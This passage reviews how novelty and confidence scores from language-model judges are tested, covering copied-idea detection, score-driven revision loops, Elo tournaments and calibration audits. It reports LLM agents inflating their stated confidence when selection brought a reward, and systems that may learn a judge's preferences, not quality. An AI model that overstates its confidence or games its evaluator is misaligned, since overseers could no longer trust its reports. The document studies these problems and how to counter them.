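Shen and colleagues describe correlations of 0.36 to 0.43 as moderate and conclude that their scorer aligns with expert judgement. Bao and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.35 and conclude that LLM judges agree only weakly with experts. Part of the small difference between these figures comes from the ratings used for comparison. Shen and colleagues compared most scores with a combination of several experts' ratings, which contains less random variation than the single author's rating that Bao and colleagues used. For example, if two experts' ratings correlate at 0.4, a judge whose scores correlate at 0.30 with one expert's ratings would correlate at 0.36 with the average of the two. The conclusions differ mainly because the baselines differ. Shen and colleagues ask whether a scorer does as well as an additional reviewer, but a single reviewer isn't a very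 good guide to novelty.

Retrieval alone doesn't explain the better results. The judge with web search did best in the study by Bao and colleagues but still reached only 0.35, and the models in RINoBench had about 25 related abstracts for every idea. Agreement may be higher in the study by Shahid and colleagues because the experts had to answer the same question as the model, using the same ten papers. A scientist reading a hypothesis about drug D also draws on conference talks, failed experiments and colleagues' opinions, few of which a literature search would find.

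How well a model's scores match expert judgement also depends on the scale. A model that gives almost everything a 3 or 4 does badly when it has to distinguish five levels. It could do much better on a yes-or-no question if the dividing line fell between 3 and 4, but a reader would then learn less from each verdict. For example, Shahid and colleagues use "novel" for both a new field of research and an old method with a new evaluation.

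Novelty scores can be reasonable evidence about which method produces newer ideas on average, even when they are much weaker evidence about any one idea, because random errors partly cancel out in an average. The scorer used by Shen and colleagues gave average scores of 5.5 to 6.4 to solutions found by analogy and 3.1 to 4.7 to solutions found by a simpler search of other fields, depending on the model that generated them. Four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 pairs of these solutions without using the scores, and 78% of their votes for the more novel solution went to the analogy method. However, they judged its solutions reasonable less often, 67% of the time compared with 86% for the simpler search.

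Agreement with experts doesn't show that a novelty score is right if the experts have missed earlier work. Afzal and colleagues describe a protein design paper that some reviewers praised for a technique of recombining proteins. Other reviewers, who knew the history of the field, pointed out that the technique already existed.

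## Whether novelty checks recognise work that has already been published

Published papers provide a stricter test of novelty scores than expert opinion does, because an earlier paper can prove that an expert was wrong to call an idea new. A researcher can reword a published paper as a new proposal, include the original among the papers a system consults, and see whether the system finds it. The researcher can then remove the original and see whether the verdict changes.

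Most systems that generate research ideas include a novelty check, which decides whether an idea is new enough to pursue. It usually searches for similar papers and has a language model judge whether any of them already contains the idea.

### Copied ideas in AI-generated research

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 natural language processing researchers to assume that AI-written research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals made with the code from Si's study, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by AI Scientist, a system that generates machine-learning ideas, tests them and writes them up.

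The experts judged that the methods in 18 of the documents (36%) were copied from one earlier paper or pieced together from two or three. The earlier papers' authors confirmed this for 12 of the documents (24%), and Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors for the other six. One confirmed copy, an example from Si's study, proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". The reviewers in Si's study had not noticed that an earlier paper used the same method and called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix.

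Telling experts to presume copying probably raised their scores. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points on the five-point scale. The 24% is therefore better evidence that copying is common than of its exact rate. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that such copying does not require intent, because language models reword ideas from their training text without attribution.

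The documents with the highest copying score had all passed a novelty check. The filter from Si's study removed only about 1% of proposals. To find out where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Finding the source paper was harder for the models than recognising the copy. When given a proposal with its source, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised the copy 89% of the time. When they had to search for the source, the rate fell to 69% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

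A novelty check that searches by textual similarity can miss published work that is worded differently. In an example from *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), such a search ranks a reworded version of an idea below different ideas that share more of its vocabulary.

All 480 proposals were copies, however, so a check that rejected everything would have scored 100%. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about one of the tests by Shahid and colleagues, in which all 58 ideas were known to be unoriginal.

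### Removing the source

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. The study started with 95 machine-learning papers published after March 2026, by which time the tested models' training data had ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworded each paper as a proposal in four ways, producing 380 disguised copies. The lightest disguise only changes "we did" to "we propose". The heaviest starts from a different problem and renames the method but keeps the technical contribution.

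Each check had access to the source and up to 19 related earlier papers. Liu and colleagues then removed the source and reran the check. The proposal was now new relative to the remaining papers, so the check should have passed it.

Liu and colleagues also wanted new ideas that were not reworded versions of existing papers, so they had Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 ideas from the abstracts of 30 NeurIPS 2025 papers. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, listed each idea's contributions and compared them with the eight closest papers from before the cutoff and the eight closest from after it. An idea counted as later realised if at least one contribution appeared in the later papers and none appeared in the earlier ones. The researchers used 400 of the 407 ideas that met this condition.

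| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Correct source named | Rejected with source removed | Later-realised ideas rejected | J | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 379 | 359 | 96.0% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | – | 260 | 98.5% | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 292 | 91 | 51.8% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | – | 117 | 39.2% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
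| CoI-Agent | 368 | 362 | 31 | 3.8% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ARC | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | – | 0 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OpenNovelty-style | 379 | 379 | 38 | 11.5% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 366 | 18 | 1.5% | 0.95 | 0.92 |

J is the share of copies rejected minus the share of later-realised ideas rejected. Δ is the share of copies rejected minus the share still rejected once the source is removed. Both are 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that rejects everything. Liu and colleagues designed ClaimNov themselves, and the OpenNovelty-style check is their simplified version of a published system.

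Si's filter rejected all 380 copied proposals when the source was present, but it also rejected 359 of them when the source was absent. A rejection was only 1.06 times as likely with the source present, so it was almost no evidence of copying. The same likelihood ratio was about 12 for CoI-Agent and about 20 for ClaimNov.

The filter still identified the correct source for 379 of the 380 copies, so someone who ignored its verdicts and read the sources it identified would have caught nearly every copy.

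Gupta and Pruthi ran almost the same filter with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it removed about 1% of proposals. The audit used Sonnet 4.6, different proposals, and small pools of closely related papers. A "novel" verdict from this filter therefore tells readers little unless they know which model produced it and which papers the model was given.

Some of the other results depend on Liu and colleagues' choices. They had to set a pass mark for ResearchAgent and ScholarEval, which produce scores without one, and they added a final verdict to AI Scientist v2. ScholarEval rejected nothing at the pass mark they chose, but at the pass mark that worked best on these data, it would have rejected 359 copies and 29.5% of the later-realised ideas.

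### Which part of a proposal is new

A good proposal can contain old parts. Suppose someone proposes to treat leukaemia with drug D, using a published method to measure cell death. The treatment could be new even though the method isn't. A reader can't tell from a single novelty score of 6 out of 10 which part is old, and a check that can only pass or reject the whole proposal may reject a new treatment because the method is old.

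ClaimNov breaks a proposal into claims. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, extracts one to four contributions and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result. ClaimNov then retrieves similar claims of the same type from the pool, at most one per paper. GPT-4o-mini rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered), and ClaimNov converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. With the ratings c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on in descending order, the novelty of a claim is:

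novelty = 1 − (c₁ + c₂/2 + c₃/4 + …) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

ClaimNov combines these values into one weighted average for the proposal, with problems weighted most and resources least. Sonnet 4.6 then reads the list of claims with their matches, ratings and abstracts, and passes or rejects the proposal. A rejection lists the earlier paper and the claims that paper already contains.

The novelty score is much less informative than the list of earlier papers. If one earlier paper fully contains a claim and nine others are unrelated to it, the claim's novelty is 0.50. If ten papers each cover half of the claim, its novelty is also 0.50, although it may well be new. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a proposal that was a heavily disguised copy scored 0.52, even though its source strongly covered three of its four claims. Sonnet 4.6 read the list, rejected the proposal and named the source,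 but it passed the proposal when the source was removed from the list.

Liu and colleagues also tested ClaimNov's numerical claim scores on 225 contributions that conference reviewers had described as either new or already established. The scores hardly separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.55 using GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.61 for plain textual similarity.

The list improved the final verdict. Sonnet 4.6 rejected 1.5% of the later-realised ideas when it had the list and 11.8% when it read the eight closest abstracts instead. A stricter rule, which rejected any proposal whose central claim appeared in an earlier paper, caught all 380 copies but also rejected 57% of the later-realised ideas.

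In another test, Liu and colleagues took 100 ideas that were later realised and inserted a contribution from an earlier paper into each. ClaimNov passed 91 of these partly new proposals, CoI-Agent passed 76 and Si's filter passed none. But ClaimNov ranked the source paper first in only 25 cases, often because it had missed the inserted claim or merged it with another. A keyword search over the whole proposal ranked the source paper first in 74 cases.

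### Accidental repeats

An AI system can also repeat earlier work without copying it closely, and ClaimNov did much worse at catching this. Opus 4.6 had matched some of the 3,000 generated ideas to a paper that already did the same thing. ClaimNov rejected only 18% of 407 such ideas, while the same judge rejected 55% when it read abstracts instead of the list of claims.

Some of these matches were wrong. Human annotators checked 15 ideas and decided that earlier papers had already done nine of them. A version of ClaimNov that always retrieved ten earlier claims rejected one of the nine. The judge with abstracts rejected seven, but it also rejected three of the six ideas that the annotators considered new. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that ClaimNov's low rate of false alarms is partly because it rarely rejects ideas.

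The later-realised ideas may also not all have been new. Annotators checked 45 of them and confirmed only 28 as new relative to the pool. After adjusting for how Liu and colleagues chose the sample, that corresponds to about 60% of all 400 ideas, so some of the rejections in the table were probably correct. But Si's filter rejected 24 of the 28 ideas confirmed as new, AI Scientist v1 rejected 11, ClaimNov two and CoI-Agent none. Of the 17 ideas the annotators judged already done, CoI-Agent rejected two and ClaimNov none.

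The audit also made the search easy, because the source was always in a pool of at most 20 papers. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers for 40 of the sources, the number of the most heavily disguised versions that ClaimNov caught fell from 35 to 28. CoI-Agent caught 35 in the larger pools, but it also rejected eight when the source was removed, compared with one for ClaimNov. Gupta and Pruthi's results suggest that searching the whole literature would be harder still.

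All the proposals were about AI, and ClaimNov's weights reflect what its designers think matters in that field. Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the ideas and the disguises, and it judged them for every check except ARC, which only compares words. When gpt-oss-120b was the final judge instead, ClaimNov caught 83% of the copies it was tested on.

ClaimNov's developers ran the comparison in which it came first. Its lead over CoI-Agent was not statistically significant once they accounted for many proposals coming from the same papers. The failure of Si's filter is much harder to attribute to the developers' choices, because the filter had its own decision rule and gave nearly the same verdicts with and without the source.

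### Scores that barely respond to earlier papers

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, apply a similar test to numerical scores. They change the set of earlier papers and check whether a paper's score moves in the right direction, without trying to decide how novel the paper is. For example, adding a copy of the paper to the set should lower the score, and replacing the set with papers from another field should raise it.

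Liu and Zhai took about 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research. The table shows how often each score fell after each of three changes. For the third change, they reworded a quarter of a paper's claims and inserted them into different earlier papers.

| Score | Exact copy added | Reworded copy added | Quarter of the claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest paper | 100% | 99% | 66% |
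| Relative Neighbor Density | 99% | 97% | 53% |
| NovaScore (compares claims) | 73% | 49% | 43% |
| AI Scientist's judge | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| RAG-Novelty (a model's 1–10 rating) | 28% | 26% | 24% |

RAG-Novelty retrieves related work and has a language model rate a paper's novelty. When the related work included an exact copy of the paper, the rating fell only 28% of the time, and it stayed the same for more than half the papers. Simple measures of textual distance did far better on whole copies but performed poorly when the overlap was spread across several papers.

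RAG-Novelty nevertheless agreed best with human reviewers. On 200 conference papers that reviewers had unanimously rated high or low for technical novelty, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with theirs. No other score's correlation exceeded 0.18. When Liu and Zhai replaced the retrieved material with material for an unrelated paper, the correlation was still 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation was close to zero. RAG-Novelty apparently gave high ratings to good papers, which reviewers also tend to call novel. A score can therefore match expert ratings well while hardly depending on the literature.

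The full OpenNovelty system compares work claim by claim and writes an assessment that cites evidence. In a smaller test, it identified all the exact copies, at least 96% of the reworded ones, and about 77% of the cases where the claims were spread across papers. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases.

Real overlaps are harder to detect than planted ones. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier paper. Adding that earlier paper to the pool lowered the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, another paper was already closer, so the score stayed the same.

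### Novelty as distance from other work

*Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Relative Neighbor Density score in the table. A program converts an idea and millions of abstracts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. It finds the 100 abstracts nearest to the idea. For the idea and each of these neighbours, it then calculates the average distance to the 50 closest abstracts. The score is the percentage of neighbours whose average distance is no larger than the idea's. A score of 80 means that 80 of the 100 neighbours are in areas at least as crowded as the idea's.

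Raw distances can be larger in one field than in another. A score that compares an idea with its neighbours avoids this problem, and it had an AUROC of 0.82 for computer science and 0.77 for medicine. Claude Sonnet 3.7, given ten related papers for each idea, reached 0.81 for computer science and 0.62 for medicine.

These figures depend on what counted as novel. The novel examples were recent papers from leading venues, and the others were older, highly cited papers from the same venues. A highly cited paper usually has many follow-up papers around it, so it should be easy to identify by a measure of crowding. In a third test, every novel paper came from medicine and every other paper from machine learning. The density score had an AUROC of 0.80, but a program that only recognised the field would have scored a perfect 1. The tests show that the score can separate isolated work from work in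 crowded areas, but not that it can find an earlier paper with the same idea.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether novelty ratings predict what researchers later publish. A language model generated 200 ideas on AI topics, half with access to papers from before June 2023 and half without. Jiang compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea with no sufficiently similar paper scored zero. Any other idea received the score of its most successful matching paper, based on that paper's citations and whether it appeared at a leading conference.

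A different model rated the ideas for novelty. Its ratings had a rank correlation of −0.29 with later impact for ideas generated with access to papers, and −0.14 for the others, which was not statistically significant. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. In one example, a broad proposal to apply game theory to AI alignment got 8 out of 10 for overall quality but matched no later paper.

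The ratings didn't predict impact, but they could still have been right about novelty, since the most original ideas may not match any later paper. The training data of the model that generated the ideas ran until December 2023, six months into the test period, so the data may have included some of the papers the ideas matched.

More importantly, Jiang's score doesn't measure whether an idea was new in June 2023. An old idea in a busy field can match a successful later paper and score highly. A low novelty rating from the judge would be correct for that idea, but it would still add to the negative correlation. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each contribution with earlier papers as well as later ones.

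## What happens to a score when the system selects or is rewarded by it

Most tests in earlier sections scored a fixed set of answers or ideas. A working research system also acts on its scores. It may generate a hundred ideas and report only the highest-scoring one, or rewrite an idea until its score rises. Either practice can make a score misleading, even if the scoring method was accurate on a fixed set.

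### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a system generates 100 ideas whose true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge gives each idea a score equal to its true quality plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The judge has no bias, so the average of many scores for one idea would approach its true quality.

The variances of quality and noise add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. On average, the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score should be about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. Half of the variance in the scores comes from quality, so the top idea's expected quality is half its score, about 1.8, and the other half is noise.

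Selection still helps, because an idea picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. A larger batch helps more, but its top score also overstates the idea's quality by more. With 1,000 ideas, the top score would be about 4.6 and the idea's quality about 2.3, so the overstatement grows from 1.8 to 2.3.

A reader who knows how noisy the judge is can correct for this by halving the score. Likewise, 80% of the claims that System Y from the first section scored at 90% were true, and that doesn't change if Y reports only those claims. But scores are less useful for choosing among the surviving ideas. In the example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all ideas, but only about 0.38 among the top tenth.

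### Revising until the score rises

The correction fails if the system scores a claim repeatedly and reports only the highest score. System Y gave 90% to two thirds of true claims and a quarter of false ones. Suppose Y rewords each claim three times without changing its meaning, scores all four versions independently with the same chances as before, and reports the highest score. About 99% of true claims will then be reported at 90%, but so will 68% of false ones. The likelihood ratio of a 90% score falls from 2.67 to 1.44. With a base rate of 60%, only 68% of the claims reported at 90% are true, instead of 80%.

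This loop exploits only luck, but a system that receives the judge's comments can also learn what the judge rewards, which may not be quality. For example, in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues, Gemini and the experts usually preferred different research questions, so revising questions to match Gemini's preferences could make them worse by the experts' standards.

In *BioDisco*, a Critic agent rates each hypothesis from 0 to 5 on novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability, for a total out of 20. A Reviewer agent identifies weak points and requests more literature or more data from a graph of known biomedical relations, and a Refiner agent rewrites the hypothesis. The loop runs up to three times, and the system then outputs the highest-scoring hypotheses. As safeguards, the prompts require the Critic to reserve a 5 for hypotheses that fully meet a criterion, and the Refiner to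 leave a hypothesis unchanged if it can only improve the style.

One example starts with the hypothesis that the protein GPR153 promotes harmful tissue growth in injured blood vessels through a pathway called YAP/TAZ. The Critic gave it 17 points. The first revision added three proteins from the graph, which raised the novelty and significance scores to 5 and the total to 19. The Reviewer then asked for better verifiability, but the next two revisions made the network of proteins more complicated, and the verifiability score stayed at 4.

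The Critic's prompt defines novelty as introducing ideas that aren't in the background text, so adding proteins is an easy way to raise the score. Each addition is also another claim that could be wrong. The final version names four proteins that the first did not. If each of their supposed roles had an independent 80% chance of being real, the chance that all four were real would be 41%.

In a separate evaluation, a language model scored 100 hypotheses from each of several versions of the system, on a scale from 0 to 3:

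| Version | Novelty | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.38 | 2.82 |
| Several agents | 2.06 | 2.70 |
| Several agents with revision | 2.46 | 2.44 |
| Several agents with search | 2.43 | 2.46 |
| Several agents with both (full system) | 2.54 | 2.54 |

Without search, revision raised novelty by 0.40 and lowered verifiability by 0.26. With search, it slightly raised both. This suggests that revision does less harm when the system can search, though the last two verifiability scores are too close to confirm this.

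Nine specialists also compared the first and last versions of ten hypotheses. They rated the last versions as more novel, so the gain in novelty doesn't appear only in the Critic's scores. They didn't consistently rate the last versions as more verifiable. The last versions were longer and more detailed, which may have made them seem more novel.

In a test with factual outcomes, the system's hypotheses about 300 pairs, such as a chemical and a gene, implied the correct direction of the relationship about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test didn't examine whether a hypothesis with 19 points is more likely to be right than one with 17. The paper warns that refining hypotheses against the system's own evaluation may make that evaluation less reliable, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

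### Winning a tournament

Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses by Elo rating, and lessons from the matches feed back into later rounds. In the standard chess formula, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions the same, so no particular rating can mean that a hypothesis is probably true. Duan and colleagues entered published abstracts in their tournament, which gave it an outside reference point, but outranking an abstract still reflects only the LLM judge's opinion.

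The order in which a judge sees two hypotheses can also affect which one wins. *BioDisco* uses a statistical model that, unlike Elo, estimates this effect and the uncertainty of each rating. For novelty, being shown first added 0.80 to the log-odds of winning, so the first of two equally good entries would win about 69% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 139 Elo points. Gottweis and colleagues report that making Co-Scientist's Ranking agent debate the two hypotheses reduced this kind of bias.

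Gottweis and colleagues also tracked the Elo ratings for 203 research goals, dividing each run into ten equal periods. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose throughout. The team treats this as a sign of improving quality and points out that the system doesn't directly optimise the Elo rating. But later hypotheses benefit from feedback about what won earlier matches, so the ratings would also rise if the system were learning the judge's preferences.

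For 15 of the goals, biomedical experts supplied their own best guesses, and Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually got higher ratings than these. After the system revised the experts' guesses, they were rated higher than its own hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues call this result preliminary. The ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament, so they could reflect better science or writing that suits the judge.

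Evidence from outside the tournament is more useful, but there is little of it. Google's researchers have reported that higher-rated answers to GPQA questions were more often correct, which suggests that the ratings help distinguish right answers from wrong ones on exam questions. For open research problems, experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 goals, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5, and with only 11 goals the difference could easily be due to chance. Co-Scientist's average ratings were 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say that these evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

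The laboratory tests don't depend on any judge's taste. Oncologists chose five drugs from 30 top-ranked candidates for leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited the cells. In a second round, experts chose three drugs without earlier preclinical evidence for this use, and one, KIRA6, worked. These results are encouraging for a system that helps experts find candidates. But they can't show that a higher Elo rating makes success more likely, because the experts helped choose the drugs and the published comparison has no low-ranked drugs.

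The KIRA6 result also depends on what counts as success. The dose needed to halve the viability of one leukaemia cell line was 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for a non-leukaemia control line. But the doses for two other leukaemia lines were 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so those lines were less sensitive than the control.

### Reviewing papers that the system wrote

AI Scientist has an automated reviewer, a language model that scores the system's finished papers as a conference referee would. Its developers, Lu and colleagues, compared the reviewer's verdicts with real conference decisions on papers written by people. Those decisions provide an outcome to test the score against, but they are themselves the opinions of referees, who often disagree. *BioDisco* cites this work as evidence that LLM evaluations correlate with expert judgement.

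An automated reviewer that predicts decisions on human papers may do worse on papers written by an AI system. For example, a machine-written paper could describe an experiment that the code never ran, and a reviewer that sees only the text might miss this. If the system keeps only the drafts with the best reviews, it will tend to keep those whose faults the reviewer overlooks. To judge how far to trust a high score, a reader would need to know how human referees rated papers the system selected in the same way.

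### When confidence brings a reward

In the loops above, a separate judge or critic supplied the score. Many other systems use agents' own stated confidence to decide whose work to pass on. If being selected gives an agent more influence, it has an incentive to overstate its confidence.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether language models respond to this incentive. For each of 200 web-search questions, six agents found documents and stated their confidence that the documents were relevant. The system would forward the work of the two most confident agents. The researchers then asked every agent to state its confidence again, using the same documents and evidence.

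Agents' average confidence was 22 percentage points higher when the request described a benefit for being selected than when it was neutral. Of the agents below the cutoff for selection, 95.8% moved above it when the benefit was described, compared with none when the request was neutral. The experiment stated the benefit explicitly, so it doesn't show that agents exaggerate in systems that never mention one. Training that rewards agents for being selected might have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't test that.

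Rewarding accuracy as well only weakly discourages small exaggerations. Zhou and colleagues used an accuracy score equal to 1 minus the squared error from the Brier score. As with the reward that Zhu and colleagues used in training, an agent scores highest on average by stating its true confidence. But an agent that is 60% confident and states 65% loses only 0.05², or 0.0025, on average. If the extra five percentage points get it selected, the benefit can easily outweigh that loss.

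With the accuracy score added, average confidence was still 7 points above neutral, and 51.6% of the agents below the cutoff crossed it. In these experiments, selection was worth 1 and the accuracy score had a weight of 1, so any exaggeration that led to selection increased the agent's total reward. A heavier weight would deter large exaggerations, but an agent close enough to the cutoff would still gain by exaggerating.

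Zhou and colleagues propose a payment rule called audited pivot scoring to remove this incentive. The system first deducts the value of being selected. It then pays a selected agent if its work proves correct, and charges it for the value that the other agents lose because it took a place. Every agent also receives the accuracy score. An agent's expected payoff is therefore:

value of its place × its believed chance of being correct − charge + expected accuracy score

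Suppose there is one place, worth 1 if the winner's answer is correct, and another agent has stated 70% confidence. An agent that believes its own answer has a 60% chance of being correct could win the place by stating 75%. It would expect to earn 0.60, but the system would deduct 0.70, the value its rival would have provided. It would also lose 0.15², or 0.0225, in accuracy score, so exaggerating would leave it 0.1225 worse off than honesty. An agent that believed its answer had an 80% chance of being correct would gain 0.10 by taking the place. If the system deducted only the winner's own benefit from the place and still awarded the accuracy score, the first agent would lose just 0.0225 by exaggerating.

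These payments require someone to check whether the work was correct. To save effort, the system audits a random sample, which must include agents it didn't select. If it audits 30% of the agents, it divides each audited payment by 0.3, which keeps the expected payment the same. But rare audits make individual payments erratic. With a 10% audit rate, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full auditing, and the system audited no agents in more than half of the cases.

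Zhou and colleagues then let agents see the expected payoff of every confidence level they could report, but the agents still chose which level to submit.

| Payment rule | Average gap between stated confidence and belief | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | Same selection as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit plus accuracy score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Benefit deducted, plus accuracy score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
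| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both rules that deducted the benefit removed nearly all the exaggeration. The simpler rule more often produced the same selection as honest reports would have, but slightly fewer agents crossed the cutoff under audited pivot scoring. Agents usually reported honestly when given a table showing that honesty was in their interest. Zhou and colleagues did not test these two rules without the table, so agents that had to work out the payoffs themselves might report less honestly.

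The main advantage of audited pivot scoring is that it penalizes harmful exaggerations more heavily. In simulations with moderate errors in the payoff calculations, 11.2% of reports changed the selection under audited pivot scoring, compared with 18.6% under the simpler rule. Both rules performed poorly when the system misestimated the benefit of being selected. A 5% error reduced the share of selections that matched those under honest reporting from 100% to 46.5% for audited pivot scoring and to about 15% for the simpler rule. The scheme also assumes that agents don't collude or receive benefits hidden from the system.

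Even honest reports can be inaccurate. The agents' original confidences had a Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. A separate method, in which the agents revised their confidences together, brought the confidences closer to the outcomes overall and improved the Brier score to 0.198. But the revised confidences were worse at identifying which agents had the best documents, so the selected documents were less relevant. Their average ranking score fell from 0.453 to 0.364 out of 1.

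## How to test whether the scores are calibrated

Checking a few hundred of a system's claims is enough to test whether its scores are calibrated. The procedure below uses a hypothetical audit as an example. The audit covers a multi-agent system that looks for compounds to block particular proteins. Given the name of a protein, the system proposes five compounds and gives each a confidence score. A laboratory then tests all five.

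### Setting up the audit

The auditors first decide what counts as one claim. "Drug D kills leukaemia cells by blocking protein P" contains two claims, because the drug could kill the cells in some other way. One score can't describe both, so every claim in this audit has the form "compound C blocks protein P".

Before they see any results, they also write down the criterion for a correct claim. Here a claim is correct if the compound, at 10 micromolar, cuts the protein's activity by at least half, averaged over three runs of the same assay. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the results could pick one that made the system look better calibrated.

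Next, the testers hold the system constant, including the model versions, the prompts, the number of agents and rounds, and the documents the agents can search. They also need a rule for replies without a usable score. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked LLM judges how likely an answer was to be correct. Up to 21% of one judge's replies contained no readable number. Afrin and Shihab had decided in advance to count such replies as 0.5. Dropping them instead could have removed the claims that were hardest for the judge.

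The auditors save every claim's score before the system ranks, revises or discards any claims. If readers will see only the claims the system selects, the auditors also save the final scores and test them separately, because selection and repeated scoring change how often a high score is right.

The technicians who run the assays don't see the scores, because someone who knows that a compound scored 0.95 may be more willing to repeat a failed run. They also test the compounds in random order.

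Finally, the auditors randomly assign 40 proteins to fitting a correction and 42 to testing it. They keep all five claims about a protein in the same group because some proteins are easy to block, and a correction fitted on three claims about such a protein would already contain information about the other two. Elahi and colleagues were stricter with their debate system, calibrating each agent's scores on one set of questions, choosing the rules for combining the scores on a second, and testing the result on a third.

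### How many claims it takes

The basic comparison is between a score and the share of claims with that score that turn out correct. The usual 95% margin of error for that share is:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of claims)

With 50 claims at 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 138 claims, and 2.5 points takes about 550. The formula is unreliable for small groups with extreme results. If 20 out of 20 claims are correct, it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range of 84% to 100%.

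Both calculations assume independent claims, but claims about the same protein tend to succeed or fail together. Kish's formula for correlated agents also works for correlated claims. If 400 claims come in clusters of five with a correlation of 0.3, they count as 400 ÷ 2.2, or about 180 independent claims. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. If the 400 claims covered only 20 proteins, with 20 compounds each, they would count as about 60, so it is better to add proteins than compounds.

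Auditors rarely know the correlation in advance, but a bootstrap doesn't require it. A program draws proteins at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the test set contains. It keeps all the claims about each protein it draws and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the audit reports a fitted correction, the program should refit it each time. Lin and colleagues found that leaving out this step made the intervals for their fitted scores about half as wide as they should have been.

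### Why a calibrated system has an ECE above zero

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives scores around 0.7, and the auditors test ten groups of 20 claims. By chance, 12 claims might be correct in one group and 16 in another, instead of the expected 14. The typical size of the gap is:

average chance gap ≈ 0.8 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ claims per group)

For these groups, that is about 0.08. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so a gap of +0.1 in one group doesn't cancel a gap of −0.1 in another. The system's ECE will therefore also be near 0.08. With 200 claims in each group, it would be about 0.03.

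Accuracy also affects chance ECE. At 90% accuracy, groups of 20 give a chance ECE of about 0.05, so a more accurate system can look better calibrated even when it isn't. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives a similar effect for a squared version of ECE.

Using fewer groups reduces the chance error but can hide real errors. Suppose claims scored 0.6 are correct 80% of the time and claims scored 0.8 only 60% of the time. A group with equal numbers of both has an average score of 0.7 and an accuracy of 70%, so the gap between score and accuracy is zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that ECE estimated from a limited sample can be too high or too low, and that using more groups doesn't always improve the estimate.

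A simulation shows how much of an ECE could be due to chance. A program keeps each claim's real score and randomly marks the claim correct or incorrect, using the score as the probability that it is correct. It then calculates the ECE and repeats the process thousands of times. If the real ECE is well within the simulated range, the audit has not found miscalibration. If the claims are clustered, the simulated outcomes should be too.

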